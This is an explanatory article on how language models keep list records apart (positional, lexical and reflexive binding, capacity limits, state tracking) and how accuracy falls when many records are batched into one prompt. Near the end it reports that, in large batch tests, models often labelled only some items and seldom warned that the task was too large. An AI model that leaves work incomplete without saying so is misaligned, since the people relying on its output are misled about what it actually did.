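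The 20% figure comes from tests in which the experimenters made the mechanisms disagree, so it doesn't measure the model's ordinary accuracy. When they made the positional mechanism agree with the lexical or the reflexive one, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave the shared answer. A blurred position should therefore cause few errors as long as a sharper signal points to the right record, but there is a risk of error when that signal is weak too.

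### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

*Y*ᵢ = *w*ₚ · *N*(*i*; *p*, σ²) + *w*ₗ · [*i* = *l*] + *w*ᵣ · [*i* = *r*].

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the places of the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point, and the *w* terms are their weights. A bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raise the score of a single group. The positional mechanism raises several groups at once, following a bell curve centred on *p*:

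*N*(*i*; *p*, σ²) = exp(−(*i* − *p*)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)).

The spread σ depends on the position *p* that the mechanism points to in a list of *n* groups: σ = α(*p*/*n*)² + β(*p*/*n*) + γ. The curve can therefore widen in the middle of the list and narrow again towards the end. The probability of group *i*'s item is exp(*Y*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*Y*ⱼ) over all groups *j*.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the formula behaves. It has five records, with the third as the target, a positional weight of 5 and no reflexive term.

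| Spread σ | Lexical weight | Right record | Each neighbour | Each outer record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 96.4% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 3 | 86.5% | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 46.5% | 15.2% | 11.5% |

In the top row, the right record scores 3.99 from position and 3 from the name, while each neighbour scores 0.54. In the bottom row, the right record scores 1.00 from position and 1 from the name, while each neighbour scores 0.88. Widening the curve also lowers its peak, so blurring reduces the right record's score while raising its neighbours' scores. A weak lexical signal does little harm when position is sharp, and a strong one limits the damage when position is blurred. When both are weak, more than half of the probability goes to other records. The right record is still the most probable answer, so a model that always chose the top answer would be correct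 in this example, but a small extra push towards a neighbour could now change the result.

To fit the real weights, the researchers ran 150 interventions for every combination of the three places in a 20-group list and averaged the results for each combination, which gave 8,000 probability distributions. They fitted the formula to 70% of these and tested it on part of the rest, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The scores below are for Gemma-2-2B on the music task, averaged over the three items a question can ask for.

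| Prediction | Similarity to the model's output |
|---|---|
| Full formula | 0.95 |
| Full formula with a single-peak positional term | 0.85 |
| Bell-curve positional term alone | 0.76 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| All probability on the positional group | 0.44 |

The older view that models find an item purely by its position scores 0.44. Its predictions are worse than treating all groups as equally likely, partly because they don't allow for near misses. Spreading the probability around the position makes the predictions much better, but they still fit the outputs less well than the full mixture does.

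Removing terms from the formula one at a time confirms the effect of reading direction. When the answer was the first item in a group, dropping the lexical term lowered the fit only from 0.95 to 0.94, but dropping the reflexive term lowered it to 0.69. When the answer was the last item, dropping the lexical term lowered the fit from 0.94 to 0.75, while dropping the reflexive term lowered it only to 0.92. Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results.

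The formula describes average behaviour under intervention, so it doesn't predict whether a particular lookup will fail. It also leaves out some interactions between the mechanisms. The lexical mechanism's effect grew and the positional mechanism's effect shrank when their targets were close together. The lexical effect shrank when its target was close to the reflexive mechanism's target.

### Similar names and newer model designs

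How much position matters depends on the model's design. In all nine models in those experiments, every layer uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which adds information about word positions to attention. Some newer hybrid models vary this by layer. In one design, some layers use position information but attend only to nearby text, while others attend to the whole text without position information.

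In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the test on 22 open models with lists of 20 groups. In all 13 models with uniform RoPE, the positional mechanism explained more answers than either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism. In all nine hybrid models (Gemma 3 and 4, Command R7B and SmolLM3), the lexical or the reflexive mechanism explained the most. Among answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, the positional mechanism accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

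These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models of 665 million parameters that others had trained with the same settings except for how they handle position. The ratio of positional to other lookups was 0.30 with uniform RoPE and 0.14 in the hybrid. A classifier could identify an item's place in the list from the model's vectors 95% of the time for the uniform model and 83% of the time for the hybrid. It could identify which object went with the item about 99% of the time for both.

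A model that looks up attributes by name should have more trouble when names are similar. To test this, the researchers hid four keys in long texts and asked for the number paired with one of them. Each key was made of four hyphenated words and paired with a seven-digit number. The researchers varied how many words the keys had in common. The table shows results for texts of 32,000 tokens. The misbinding rates are calculated from the reported accuracies and the share of errors that gave another key's number.

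| Words in common | Uniform RoPE: correct | Uniform RoPE: misbinding | Hybrid: correct | Hybrid: misbinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 97% | 3% | 76% | 23% |
| 1 of 4 | 92% | 7% | 68% | 28% |
| 2 of 4 | 83% | 15% | 47% | 44% |
| 3 of 4 | 68% | 25% | 39% | 51% |

Similar keys caused misbinding in both designs, but far more in the hybrid. The hybrid was much better at tasks that required several values at once, so it isn't simply a weaker model. Its greater use of names may not explain the whole difference. A third model used RoPE in every layer but limited some layers to nearby text. It found items by position about as often as the uniform model but did worse on this test, although about half of its errors gave none of the four numbers.

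This suggests how Marta Jansen could receive Marta Jensen's refund even though their requests are not adjacent. Marks based on order would not confuse the two, but a lexical lookup might. If it matches "Jensen" almost as well as "Jansen", part of the boost meant for one request goes to the other. Models that rely on position should therefore mix up neighbouring records more often, while models that rely on names should more often mix up records with similar names. The hybrid test used very small models, and larger ones may separate similar names better.

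### Filler text and "lost in the middle"

Real records contain more than names and values. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote 1,000 filler sentences with nothing to bind, such as "this is a known fact", and inserted them between the groups of a list. They tested Gemma-2-2B this way on the task about objects in boxes, with at most 500 tokens of filler between one group and the next.

The pattern stayed much the same up to about ten times the original length. Beyond that, the model relied less on the lexical mechanism and slightly more on the positional one, even though the positional signal blurred further. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

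The researchers suggest that this might explain the effect described in "Lost in the Middle", a 2024 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues. Models answered questions best when the relevant document came at the start or end of a long prompt, and worst when it came in the middle. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one small model and one task. The blur in the padding test also covered nearly the whole first half of the list, so the two patterns don't quite match.

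Borun Chowdhury (2026) proposes a different origin in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, arguing mathematically that the pattern exists in a transformer before any training. Because tokens can read only what precedes them, the start of a prompt has an outsized influence on everything later. The last token has a direct route to the output through the residual stream. The influence of the tokens in between shrinks rapidly as the number of layers grows. Training can work against this bias, and Chowdhury doesn't consider it insurmountable. The argument could explain why models favour the ends of a prompt, but would not by itself explain why adding groups makes the middle blurrier when the text length stays the same.

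In newer models, the answer's position has only a small effect on document questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave eight models 20 documents at a time and moved the one with the answer to five different places. In English, the gap between the best and worst places was 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions per language, gaps of two or three points may be partly due to chance. DeepSeek-V4's gap in Arabic was larger, at 6.2 points. All these figures are for answers without extended reasoning. Li and colleagues conclude that models that write out a long chain of reasoning first have almost no position bias.

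A small gap on this test doesn't rule out misbinding in a batch. Only one of the 20 documents contained the answer, so a model could find it by looking for relevant content. In a list of refund requests, every record contains an amount that would fit the question, and the model has to pick the one that belongs to the right customer.

### Race conditions

A lookup can also fail because information reaches a word too late. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) describes a conversation in which a user told Google's Gemini that John was going fishing and walked to the bank. Gemini correctly took this to be a river bank. But when the user asked whether John could use an ATM "at this bank", it said yes.

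They explain such errors as race conditions, a computing term for when processes run in parallel but must finish in a certain order. The vector at "bank" has to take in the information about fishing, a process called contextualization, over the same layers in which the words of the question read from "bank". If the question reads from "bank" in layer 15 but the river meaning is complete only in layer 25, the question gets the wrong meaning, and later layers cannot send the corrected one back to earlier layers.

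Lepori and colleagues tested this mainly on Gemma-2-9B, with yes-or-no questions about ambiguous words, renamed capital cities and the gender of people in various professions. Adding up to five unrelated sentences reduced accuracy sharply, although even the longest prompts had only 100 to 200 tokens. Blocking attention to the unrelated sentences raised accuracy, and blocking attention to the relevant clue lowered it. Both interventions affected accuracy only in roughly the first half of the layers. The researchers could read the model's eventual answer from its activations by about layer 20.

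They then took the vector at the ambiguous word from a late layer and inserted it into an early one, which made more answers correct. This also worked when they held the vector fixed in the layers between, so the benefit came from having the right meaning earlier and not from extra processing. Random noise helped far less. However, they tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted a success if any pair worked, so the results show that a repair exists, not that it would be easy to find in practice. They found similar effects in Llama-2-13B.

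None of these tests involved lists of records, but the reflexive mechanism seems open to the same problem. In Gemma-2-2B, the vectors of the listed items hold the pointer in layers 6 to 12, and the queried word collects it in layers 8 to 12. The last token then reads from the queried word in layers 11 to 16. If a long or complicated record delayed the pointer by a few layers, the queried word might read too early and pick up nothing useful. The model would then have to rely on position. Reasoning models are nearly immune to position bias, which fits this account but would fit other explanations too. On this account, a model that first writes "request 4 is Marta Jansen, $87.25" makes the link available in the text from the lowest layer onwards.

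### From templates to real records

Nearly all of the evidence on the three mechanisms comes from template sentences with two or three items per group. The items were words from sets of 23 to 80, and no item appeared twice in a list. One of the ten tasks resembles business data, with Python entries that each hold a name and a country. For two tasks, Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the wording at random among 12 phrasings, such as "is stored in" and "ended up in". The pattern stayed the same, so exact repetition of a sentence does not explain it.

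More natural text seems to weaken the positional signal, at least in some models. When *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* moved its test from plain lists to short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences, the share of answers that followed the added change fell from 84% to 45% in Qwen, from 54% to 42% in Gemma and from 36% to 14% in Llama.

It is also unclear what a model counts as one place in the list when a record has many fields. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. The same three models treated her as second in at least 96% of cases, so they count facts rather than names. A customer record might give the order date, item, complaint and refund in four separate sentences. If a model counted each sentence as a fact, five customers would make a list of 20, and the blur would begin after far fewer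 records than the experiments suggest. If it counted customers, it would need another signal to choose among the fields. For facts with two roles, such as who loves and who is loved, the models' vectors encoded both the fact and the role, but a record with 15 fields requires much finer distinctions.

Real records also repeat values: several tickets may have the status "shipped", and the same customer may appear twice. A lexical or reflexive lookup can then match more than one place, and the single peak in the formula no longer applies. In the experiments, the model answered one question about one group, but an agent usually has to write out a whole table. It writes each customer's name just before the amount, which gives the lexical mechanism a new cue on every line, but the lines it has already written add another set of names and amounts to the context.

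## How many bindings a model can keep apart

As a list grows, the marks that distinguish its records get closer together and lookups become less precise, so at some point a model should stop keeping the records apart. To find that point, Ravulapalli and Chadha gave open models a list of K pairs, each an entity and a one-word task, followed by D tokens of unrelated filler and a query such as "The task for [entity] is:". The tasks came from a pool of 25, and an answer counted as correct if the model scored the right task above the other 24, so random guessing would be correct 4% of the time.

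Let *p*(K) be the share of correct answers at load K and *b* the guessing rate. The share of its single-pair performance that a model retains is

*r*(K) = (*p*(K) − *b*) / (*p*(1) − *b*).

K₅₀ is the load at which *r* falls to one half, which the researchers read off a smooth curve fitted to the results. For a model that recalls a single pair 96% of the time, recall at K₅₀ is 50%. Their second measure, *k*\*, is coarser because it is the smallest tested load at which recall is below that halfway point.

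### Capacity and model size

Ravulapalli and Chadha measured full recall curves for 12 models of up to about 3 billion parameters. One was still above the halfway point at 64 pairs, the largest load tested. For the other 11, K₅₀ grew as model size to the power 0.82, so doubling the parameters multiplied K₅₀ by about 1.8. The fitted line gives roughly 11 pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 27 for one with 3 billion, but individual models can lie far from it. OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta, reached 38 pairs, compared with about 13 on the fitted line. The 11 models belong to only four families, so the exponent is uncertain (95% interval 0.67 to 1.25), and the researchers identified the pattern only after seeing the data.

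In a wider test of models with up to 12 billion parameters, *k*\* ranged from 3 to 24, the highest value the test could measure. This range covers 29 models and leaves out a thirtieth that could barely recall a single pair.

| Models | Parameters | *k*\* |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 3, 10, at least 24, 16 |
| 17 models with older training recipes | up to 12B | median 3 |
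| 12 models with modern recipes | up to 7B | median 16 |

A model's recipe is everything that goes into it besides its size, including its data and architecture. Pythia, an older family, gained almost nothing from a 29-fold increase in parameters. That suggests the recipe matters a lot, although the results for older and modern models overlap. The older OPT-6.7B reached a *k*\* of 24, while OLMoE, a modern model, reached only 6. In the full curves, recipe made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for size, but only three of the 11 models were modern. Training OLMo-2-7B to follow instructions left its *k*\* at 16 at every stage.

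Ravulapalli and Chadha tested no frontier model, so a company can't use these figures to work out how many refund requests its current agent can handle. The figures also depend on the setup. For example, OPT-1.3B has a K₅₀ of 38 but a *k*\* of 10.

The halfway point is also much too lenient for paying refunds. On the fitted curves, the load at which a model retains a share *q* of its single-pair performance is

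K_q = K₅₀ · ((1 − *q*)/*q*)^(1/β),

where β measures how steeply recall falls. Take two invented models, one with a K₅₀ of 30 and a slope of 0.8, the other with a K₅₀ of 15 and a slope of 1.8. The first looks twice as good, but it retains 90% of its performance only up to about two pairs, while the second does so up to about four. Both slopes are within the range that the researchers measured, and models with higher capacity did tend to have gentler slopes. The fit is only approximate near K = 1, so a buyer with a strict requirement should measure recall at the load in question and not infer it from K₅₀.

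### What filler text does to the curve

Adding 256 filler tokens between the list and the query lowered single-pair recall in the 12 models by a median of 14 percentage points. The loss ranged from 2 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 54 for Pythia-410M. With only one pair in the list, there is no other record to take a value from, so this loss can't be misbinding.

Filler may also appear to reduce the number of bindings a model can handle when it has only lowered single-pair accuracy. Suppose a model recalls one pair 94% of the time without filler and 76% with it. Its accuracy above the 4% guessing rate falls from 90 points to 72, so it keeps *g* = 0.8 of its single-pair performance. If extra pairs do the same proportional damage as before, *r*(K) is unchanged and every point on the curve is 0.8 times its former height above chance. The halfway load is the same as before when measured against the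 new 72-point baseline, but against the old 90-point baseline the model reaches halfway when 0.8 · *r*(K) = 0.5, or *r*(K) = 0.625, which happens at a smaller load.

The median model kept 54% of its capacity relative to its performance without filler, but 96% relative to its own single-pair level with filler. The slopes of the measured curves did not change consistently. Much of the apparent loss of capacity may therefore be a general loss of recall that affects one record as much as twenty.

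Another of their tests suggests that this is only part of the explanation. With the number of pairs fixed at eight, median recall across eight models fell from 54% without filler to 20% with 256 tokens of it. The typical drop in single-pair recall would have lowered it only to about 46%. The two tests used partly different models, so the comparison is rough. The models with the highest capacity did not consistently withstand filler best.

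### Lost or not found

When recall fails, the model may have lost the binding, or it may still hold the binding and fail to find it. Ravulapalli and Chadha show that a recall curve cannot distinguish the two. If *s* is the probability that the binding survives and *a* the probability that the model then finds it, and the model otherwise guesses, recall is

*p* = *b* + (1 − *b*) · *s* · *a*.

With a guessing rate of 4%, recall of 52% means that *s* · *a* = 0.5. The model may have lost half its bindings and found all the rest, or kept them all and found half. The answers depend only on the product, so testing more prompts would not show which happened. The difference matters for repairs because a second lookup could recover a binding that the model still holds, but not one that it has lost.

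Evidence from inside models favours failed retrieval, at least on one related task. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested 15 models of up to 14 billion parameters on the N-back task. The model reads a stream of letters and reports whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. The usual error is to accept a lure, a letter that matches one at the wrong distance. With N = 2, models accepted a median of 79% of lures one place off, but only 4% of other non-matches.

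The models failed to use information about matches that was present in their activations. Their answers barely separated true matches from lures, but a simple classifier trained on the same activations separated them almost perfectly and identified 95% of the lures that the model had mistaken for matches at N = 2. When models missed a true match, the attention heads most important to the task had usually still attended to the correct letter.

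Gong then tried two fixes. Sharpening the attention of the most important heads hardly improved performance. Partly erasing the identity of the other letters from the activations improved it in 42 of 43 comparisons, and Qwen2.5-14B then did better with N = 3 than it normally did with N = 2. The erasure is only useful in experiments, because the experimenter must already know which letter is the target. N-back also tests recall by distance, whereas a refund agent looks up a name, so the balance between bindings the model has lost and bindings it fails to find could differ for the agent.

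*Slot Machines* describes another case in which a model holds information but doesn't always use it. In Qwen3-32B, the tokens that describe one character also carry the previous character's traits, in a form that a classifier can read. The model uses this copy to work out who came after whom, but not to answer which character has a given trait.

### Does overlap cause the errors?

If similar internal codes cause confusion, a model should fail most often on entities whose vectors resemble those of others in the list. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this trial by trial in seven models. They predicted each error from the pair's position in the list and from the overlap between entity vectors. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

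Predictions based only on an entity's place in the list scored between 0.593 and 0.843. Adding overlap barely changed the score (by −0.0005 to +0.0048). Overlap also did not predict which wrong answer the model would give. The model answered with the most similar entity's task in 12% to 19% of failures, against 20% expected by chance.

This need not contradict Feng and Steinhardt's finding that a model confuses two people when an experimenter moves their marks close together, because the two studies measured different things. Ravulapalli and Chadha took their vectors at the entity's name, before the model had read the task that went with it. A classifier could identify the entity from those vectors every time, but it could identify the task only at chance. They were therefore comparing the codes for names, which may be well separated even when the marks that link names to tasks are not. Their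 result counts against the idea that ordinary overlap between names explains most errors. It doesn't rule out errors from marks that are too close together, or the confusion that Enouen and Galhotra found between keys that share most of their words.

Gong's result also suggests that competing content causes errors later, when the model turns what it has retrieved into an answer. A measure of overlap at the names could easily miss this. Position in the list predicts errors but doesn't explain them. This pattern fits the positional mechanism that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe, but these models recalled the start of the list best and their recall did not improve again at the end, perhaps because filler separated the list from the query.

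### Tests on larger models

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested models from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. Their prompts updated 46 keys, such as "tools" or "landform", 125 or 350 times each, and the model had to give the latest value of some or all of them. The update stream was the same length however many keys the question covered. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, was almost perfect when asked about two keys but scored below 5% when asked about all 46. Every model's accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of keys asked about. Hundreds of outdated values competed with each correct one, so these results don't purely measure how many bindings a model can keep apart.

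Longer values also made the task harder. With 20 updates per key, extending each value from one word to ten brought every model below 40%. A record that holds addresses and complaint texts may therefore use more capacity than one that holds only an amount.

Wang and Sun conclude that all these demands draw on one limited resource, which grows with model size but not with the length of text a model accepts. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) disputes that there is a single resource. It reports that parameter count explained 49% of the variation in how well models resist interference from later entries, but only 6% for earlier entries. The two abilities were weakly correlated, at 0.21. If this is right, a single capacity figure would not describe a model.

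Large models make few mistakes when they have only a few bindings to track. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, used short stories in which people move up to four objects between places. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B had close to perfect accuracy throughout. Human readers had 40 seconds per story, and when they had to write the answer themselves, their accuracy fell from 87% with one object to 65% with three.

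Pythia preferred the right ending 53.5% of the time at 70 million parameters and 89.6% at 12 billion, although its *k*\* hardly changed with size. These results are compatible because a larger model can become more reliable with four items without being able to handle many more.

### Records that change

Marta Jansen's refund changed from $95.00 to $87.25 while her request was open, and real records often change many times. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a set of tests that separates four kinds of record by how they change. A value may stay fixed, a new value may replace it, an update may depend on the current value (as in "add $5 to her refund"), or two records may exchange values.

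Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well on fixed and replaced values. On the other two kinds, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. To track a replaced value, a model only has to find the last relevant line, but to follow a chain of exchanges it has to use every line that affected the record.

Layout also affected accuracy. Small open models were nearly perfect on fixed values in one text format and close to chance when the same sequence appeared as named spreadsheet cells. The larger 7-billion-parameter models also did better on long sequences in the easier format. A capacity measured on plain sentences may therefore not apply to a table of customers.

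Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, used four objects throughout and varied how many times the objects swapped locations. The table shows how many swaps a model could handle before it stopped locating an object correctly more than half the time, with written reasoning off and on.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 131 | at least 328 |
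| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | at least 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | at least 700 |

Reasoning raised the limit in 12 of the 13 models that Dai and Fan tested with and without it, by a median factor of 4.6. A model that writes out the new locations after each swap can look up the latest ones instead of working through the whole history at once.

At and beyond the limit, models still reported the last swap correctly 89% of the time. When the prompt stated the final locations, they answered 96% of questions correctly. They could read the swap history and use the final locations, but they could not work out those locations themselves. This failure differs from forgetting four bindings, and it would produce wrong answers even with very few records.

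*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* suggests why. CodeLlama-13B appears to gather the relevant facts all at once when the question names a box, rather than updating each box as it reads about objects being put in or taken out. When an object leaves a box, the model attaches a tag that suppresses that object as an answer for every box. If an agent treated records this way, cancelling one customer's $50 refund could contaminate another customer's record, making the agent less likely to report that customer's valid $50 refund.

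### Getting every field right

All these tests score answers one at a time, but a refund run is correct only if every field is correct. If an agent gets each field right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the probability that all *m* fields are right is 0.99^*m*, which is 61% for 50 fields and 13% for 200.

Errors in a batch are unlikely to be independent, since one slip can shift a whole column. Without that assumption, if *pⱼ* is the probability that field *j* is right, then

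max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − *pⱼ*)) ≤ P(all fields right) ≤ min *pⱼ*.

The table applies this to fields that are each right 99% of the time.

| Fields | If errors are independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 50% | 99% |
| 200 | 13% | 0% | 99% |
| 369 | 2% | 0% | 99% |

Whole-batch accuracy is highest when all the errors fall in the same few batches. If one batch in a hundred is wrong in every field and the others are perfect, each field and each whole batch is right 99% of the time. For 50 fields, whole-batch accuracy is lowest when no batch contains more than one error, because the same number of errors then spoils as many batches as possible. The average accuracy per field is the same in both cases, so anyone who needs whole batches to be correct has to score whole batches.

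The last row is plausible. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for turning documents into structured data, includes a form with 369 fields. Across the benchmark, six models, including GPT-5, produced validly formatted output in only 51% of attempts, and about 73% of the fields in those outputs were correct. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) scored insurance claims by field, by object and by whole claim, and reports a larger gap at the two stricter levels.

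The lower bound also gives a per-field accuracy target that holds however errors cluster. If each field is right with probability at least 1 − ε/*m*, all *m* fields are right with probability at least 1 − ε. For 200 fields and a 95% chance of a perfect batch, the target is 99.975% per field, or one error in 4,000. This is only slightly stricter than the target for independent errors, which is about one error in 3,900.

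## What happens to accuracy when many records share one prompt

People put many records into one prompt mainly to save money. Each call to a language model repeats the same instructions and worked examples, and the provider charges for every token. *Batch Prompting* (Cheng, Kasai and Yu, 2023) proposed spreading this fixed text over several questions. Each prompt contained numbered questions, and the model returned numbered answers. If a prompt has 12 worked examples, each about as long as a question, a call with one question uses about 13 question-lengths of text. A call with six questions uses about 18, or three per answer. On OpenAI's Codex, an early model, putting six questions in each prompt cut costs by up to a factor of five.

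Putting several questions in one prompt changed Codex's accuracy by between −4.0 and +3.0 percentage points across ten benchmarks, but those figures use the best batch size for each benchmark. Accuracy typically fell as batches grew. Cheng and colleagues examined five of the benchmarks more closely, and on four of them accuracy dropped markedly at six questions per batch. The largest saving therefore came at the batch size where accuracy fell most. Accuracy also dropped more steeply when each question came with a longer input.

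Using a separate prompt for each question can still be expensive. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, estimate that having a model predict 25 million individual answers to the World Values Survey this way would cost at least $11,126 with GPT-6 Astra and $58,552 with Claude Fable 5.

### How large a batch can be

Most of the cost saving from batching comes from the first few records, and large batches risk a steep loss of accuracy. Xu, Zhao and Xie (2026), in *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting*, tested three Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on batches of up to 64. For sorting news stories by topic, the shared instructions made up 59.5% of the cost of a single query. By that figure, a batch of 16 saves about 56%, and no batch size could save more than 59.5%. Accuracy held roughly steady below 16 news stories or 8 school maths problems, then fell steeply,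 especially for the smallest model.

Commercial models can handle much larger batches of short, easy texts. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these models 3,962 tweets that experts had already classified. Six of the eight stayed within 2 percentage points of their single-record baseline in batches of up to 100. *PromptPack* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 nano labelled advertisements 20 at a time with no clear drop in the labels' usefulness for recommendations, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a small one.

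Accuracy on harder judgments can drop as soon as a prompt contains a second item. In *BatchGEMBA*, Larionov and Eger (2025) had models grade translations by listing their errors. The correlation between GPT-4o's grades and human grades fell from 0.613 with one translation per prompt to 0.340 with two, and to nearly zero with 16. The decline was erratic, and some versions of the test had better results with four translations than with two. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so these figures are better evidence about the task than about what current models can do.

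A stable average score can hide a growing number of missing predictions. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82% or 83% at every batch size from 10 to 50, while the share of items for which the model returned no prediction rose from 2.9% to 41.5%. If the missing predictions at that highest rate had counted as errors and fallen evenly across the classes, F1 could not have exceeded 74%, even with every other label right. The score must therefore leave most of them out, and anyone choosing a batch size by F1 alone would have picked the one where 41.5% of items had no prediction.

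Batching can also make a model intervene less often. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) found that models correcting grammar left more sentences untouched as batches grew. Precision rose and recall fell. The three stronger models did best with 15 sentences per prompt, because they made needless edits when given one sentence at a time. A refund agent that similarly flagged fewer problems in larger batches might miss a fraudulent request.

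Such shifts can change many individual decisions without changing accuracy much, since some verdicts become wrong while others become right. *Judged in Company* (2026) compared verdicts on items judged alone and in batches, for example on whether a text is harmful. Even a majority vote over 15 different batches disagreed with the single-item verdict for 8.4% to 17.8% of items. Voting should remove most of the variation caused by an item's particular neighbours, so most of this disagreement probably comes from batching itself. Adjusting the threshold until batches flagged as many items as single prompts did removed at most about half of the disagreement, which is cross-record contamination rather than misbinding.

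### Sixteen models and up to 2,000 items

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, March 2026) is the fullest test of large batches. It gave sixteen models between 2 and 2,000 items at a time. In eight simple tasks, the models had to add up the answers to easy arithmetic questions or count things such as odd numbers, positive film reviews, paragraphs in English or mentions of people.

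The researchers kept only items that nine of the models each answered correctly when given one at a time, so that no item would cause trouble on its own. This left 88% to 100% of the items, depending on the task. They expected the other seven models, which include larger versions of the closed models, to do about as well. They drew five random sets of items for each task and set size, and counted a run as a success only if the final total was exactly right.

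Success rates fell slightly up to about 100 items and noticeably above 200. With 1,000 items or more, no model got the total right in more than 40% of runs, and at 2,000 every model was below 20%. The table gives averages over all tasks and sizes for eight of the sixteen models.

| Model | Exact total | No usable output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Grok 4 | 70.6% | 1.3% |
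| Qwen3-Thinking | 69.4% | 3.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 62.3% | 16.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 0.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.7% | 4.2% |

The collapse looks less dramatic given how strict the score is. If a model got each item right 99.9% of the time, regardless of the number of items, and its errors were independent and never cancelled out, it would get the total right for 90% of sets of 100 items, 37% of sets of 1,000 and 14% of sets of 2,000. That is close to the observed pattern, even though this model's accuracy on each item never falls. Processing the items in separate calls and adding up the results would give the same curve.

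The errors on individual items suggest that the real models did get worse. In a second version of the test, Chen and colleagues had twelve open or cheaper models label every item before giving the total. The imaginary model would make about two mistakes in a failed run of 2,000 items, and fewer in a shorter one. The real models averaged between 5.5 and 117 mistakes per failed run, depending on the model.

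Chen and colleagues sorted the failures in these 4,620 runs by type.

| Failure | What happened | When it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Numbering error | The item numbers did not run from 1 to the last item | Omissions almost only at 500 items or more |
| Item error | At least one label was wrong | Even in small sets |
| Aggregation error | Every label was right but the total was wrong | Across set sizes |
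| Item and aggregation error | Both went wrong | About 25% to 45% of failures above 100 items |
| Unparseable output | A program could not read the answer | Much more often above 200 items, reaching nearly 30% at 2,000 |
| Input too long | The items did not fit into the context | Mostly above 200 items, in the language task |

Models differed in how often they failed and in how many items they got wrong when they did. Grok 4 Fast mislabelled something in 22% of runs and averaged 117 wrong items per failed run. Gemini 2.5 Flash mislabelled something in 13% of runs and averaged fewer than six. We would expect long stretches of errors if a model lost its place in the list, but the counts alone aren't enough to confirm this. Some of the failures at the largest sizes may also come from Chen and colleagues' limit of 20,000 output tokens per answer, which leaves only ten tokens per item when there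 are 2,000 items.

The models seldom warned that a task was too large for them. In 171 runs, a model labelled some items but not others, and it suggested working in batches in only 27 of those runs. GPT-5 Nano acknowledged the difficulty most often, in 19 of its 28 incomplete runs.

Shuffling the items barely affected success. This result is compatible with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that models handle the middle of a list less precisely, because a shuffle only changes which items are in the middle. A model with that weakness would make about as many mistakes after the shuffle as before.

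These results may understate what the newest models can do. The survey study by Li and colleagues covers DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.7-Max, but no comparable batch test of GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5 seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### More items or more text

A prompt with more records is usually longer, so either the number of records or the length of the prompt could cause the errors. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues padded each item with sentences such as "The grass is green", placed between markers labeling the text as irrelevant. The padding increased the average item from 136 to 326 tokens. For any given number of items, the success rate stayed about the same, wherever they put the padding within the item.

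They also compared sets of unusually long items with sets of unusually short ones. Success had a rank correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with total length, where −1 would mean that success always falls as the other quantity rises. Among sets with the same number of items, the correlation with length was between −0.05 and 0.12, indistinguishable from zero.

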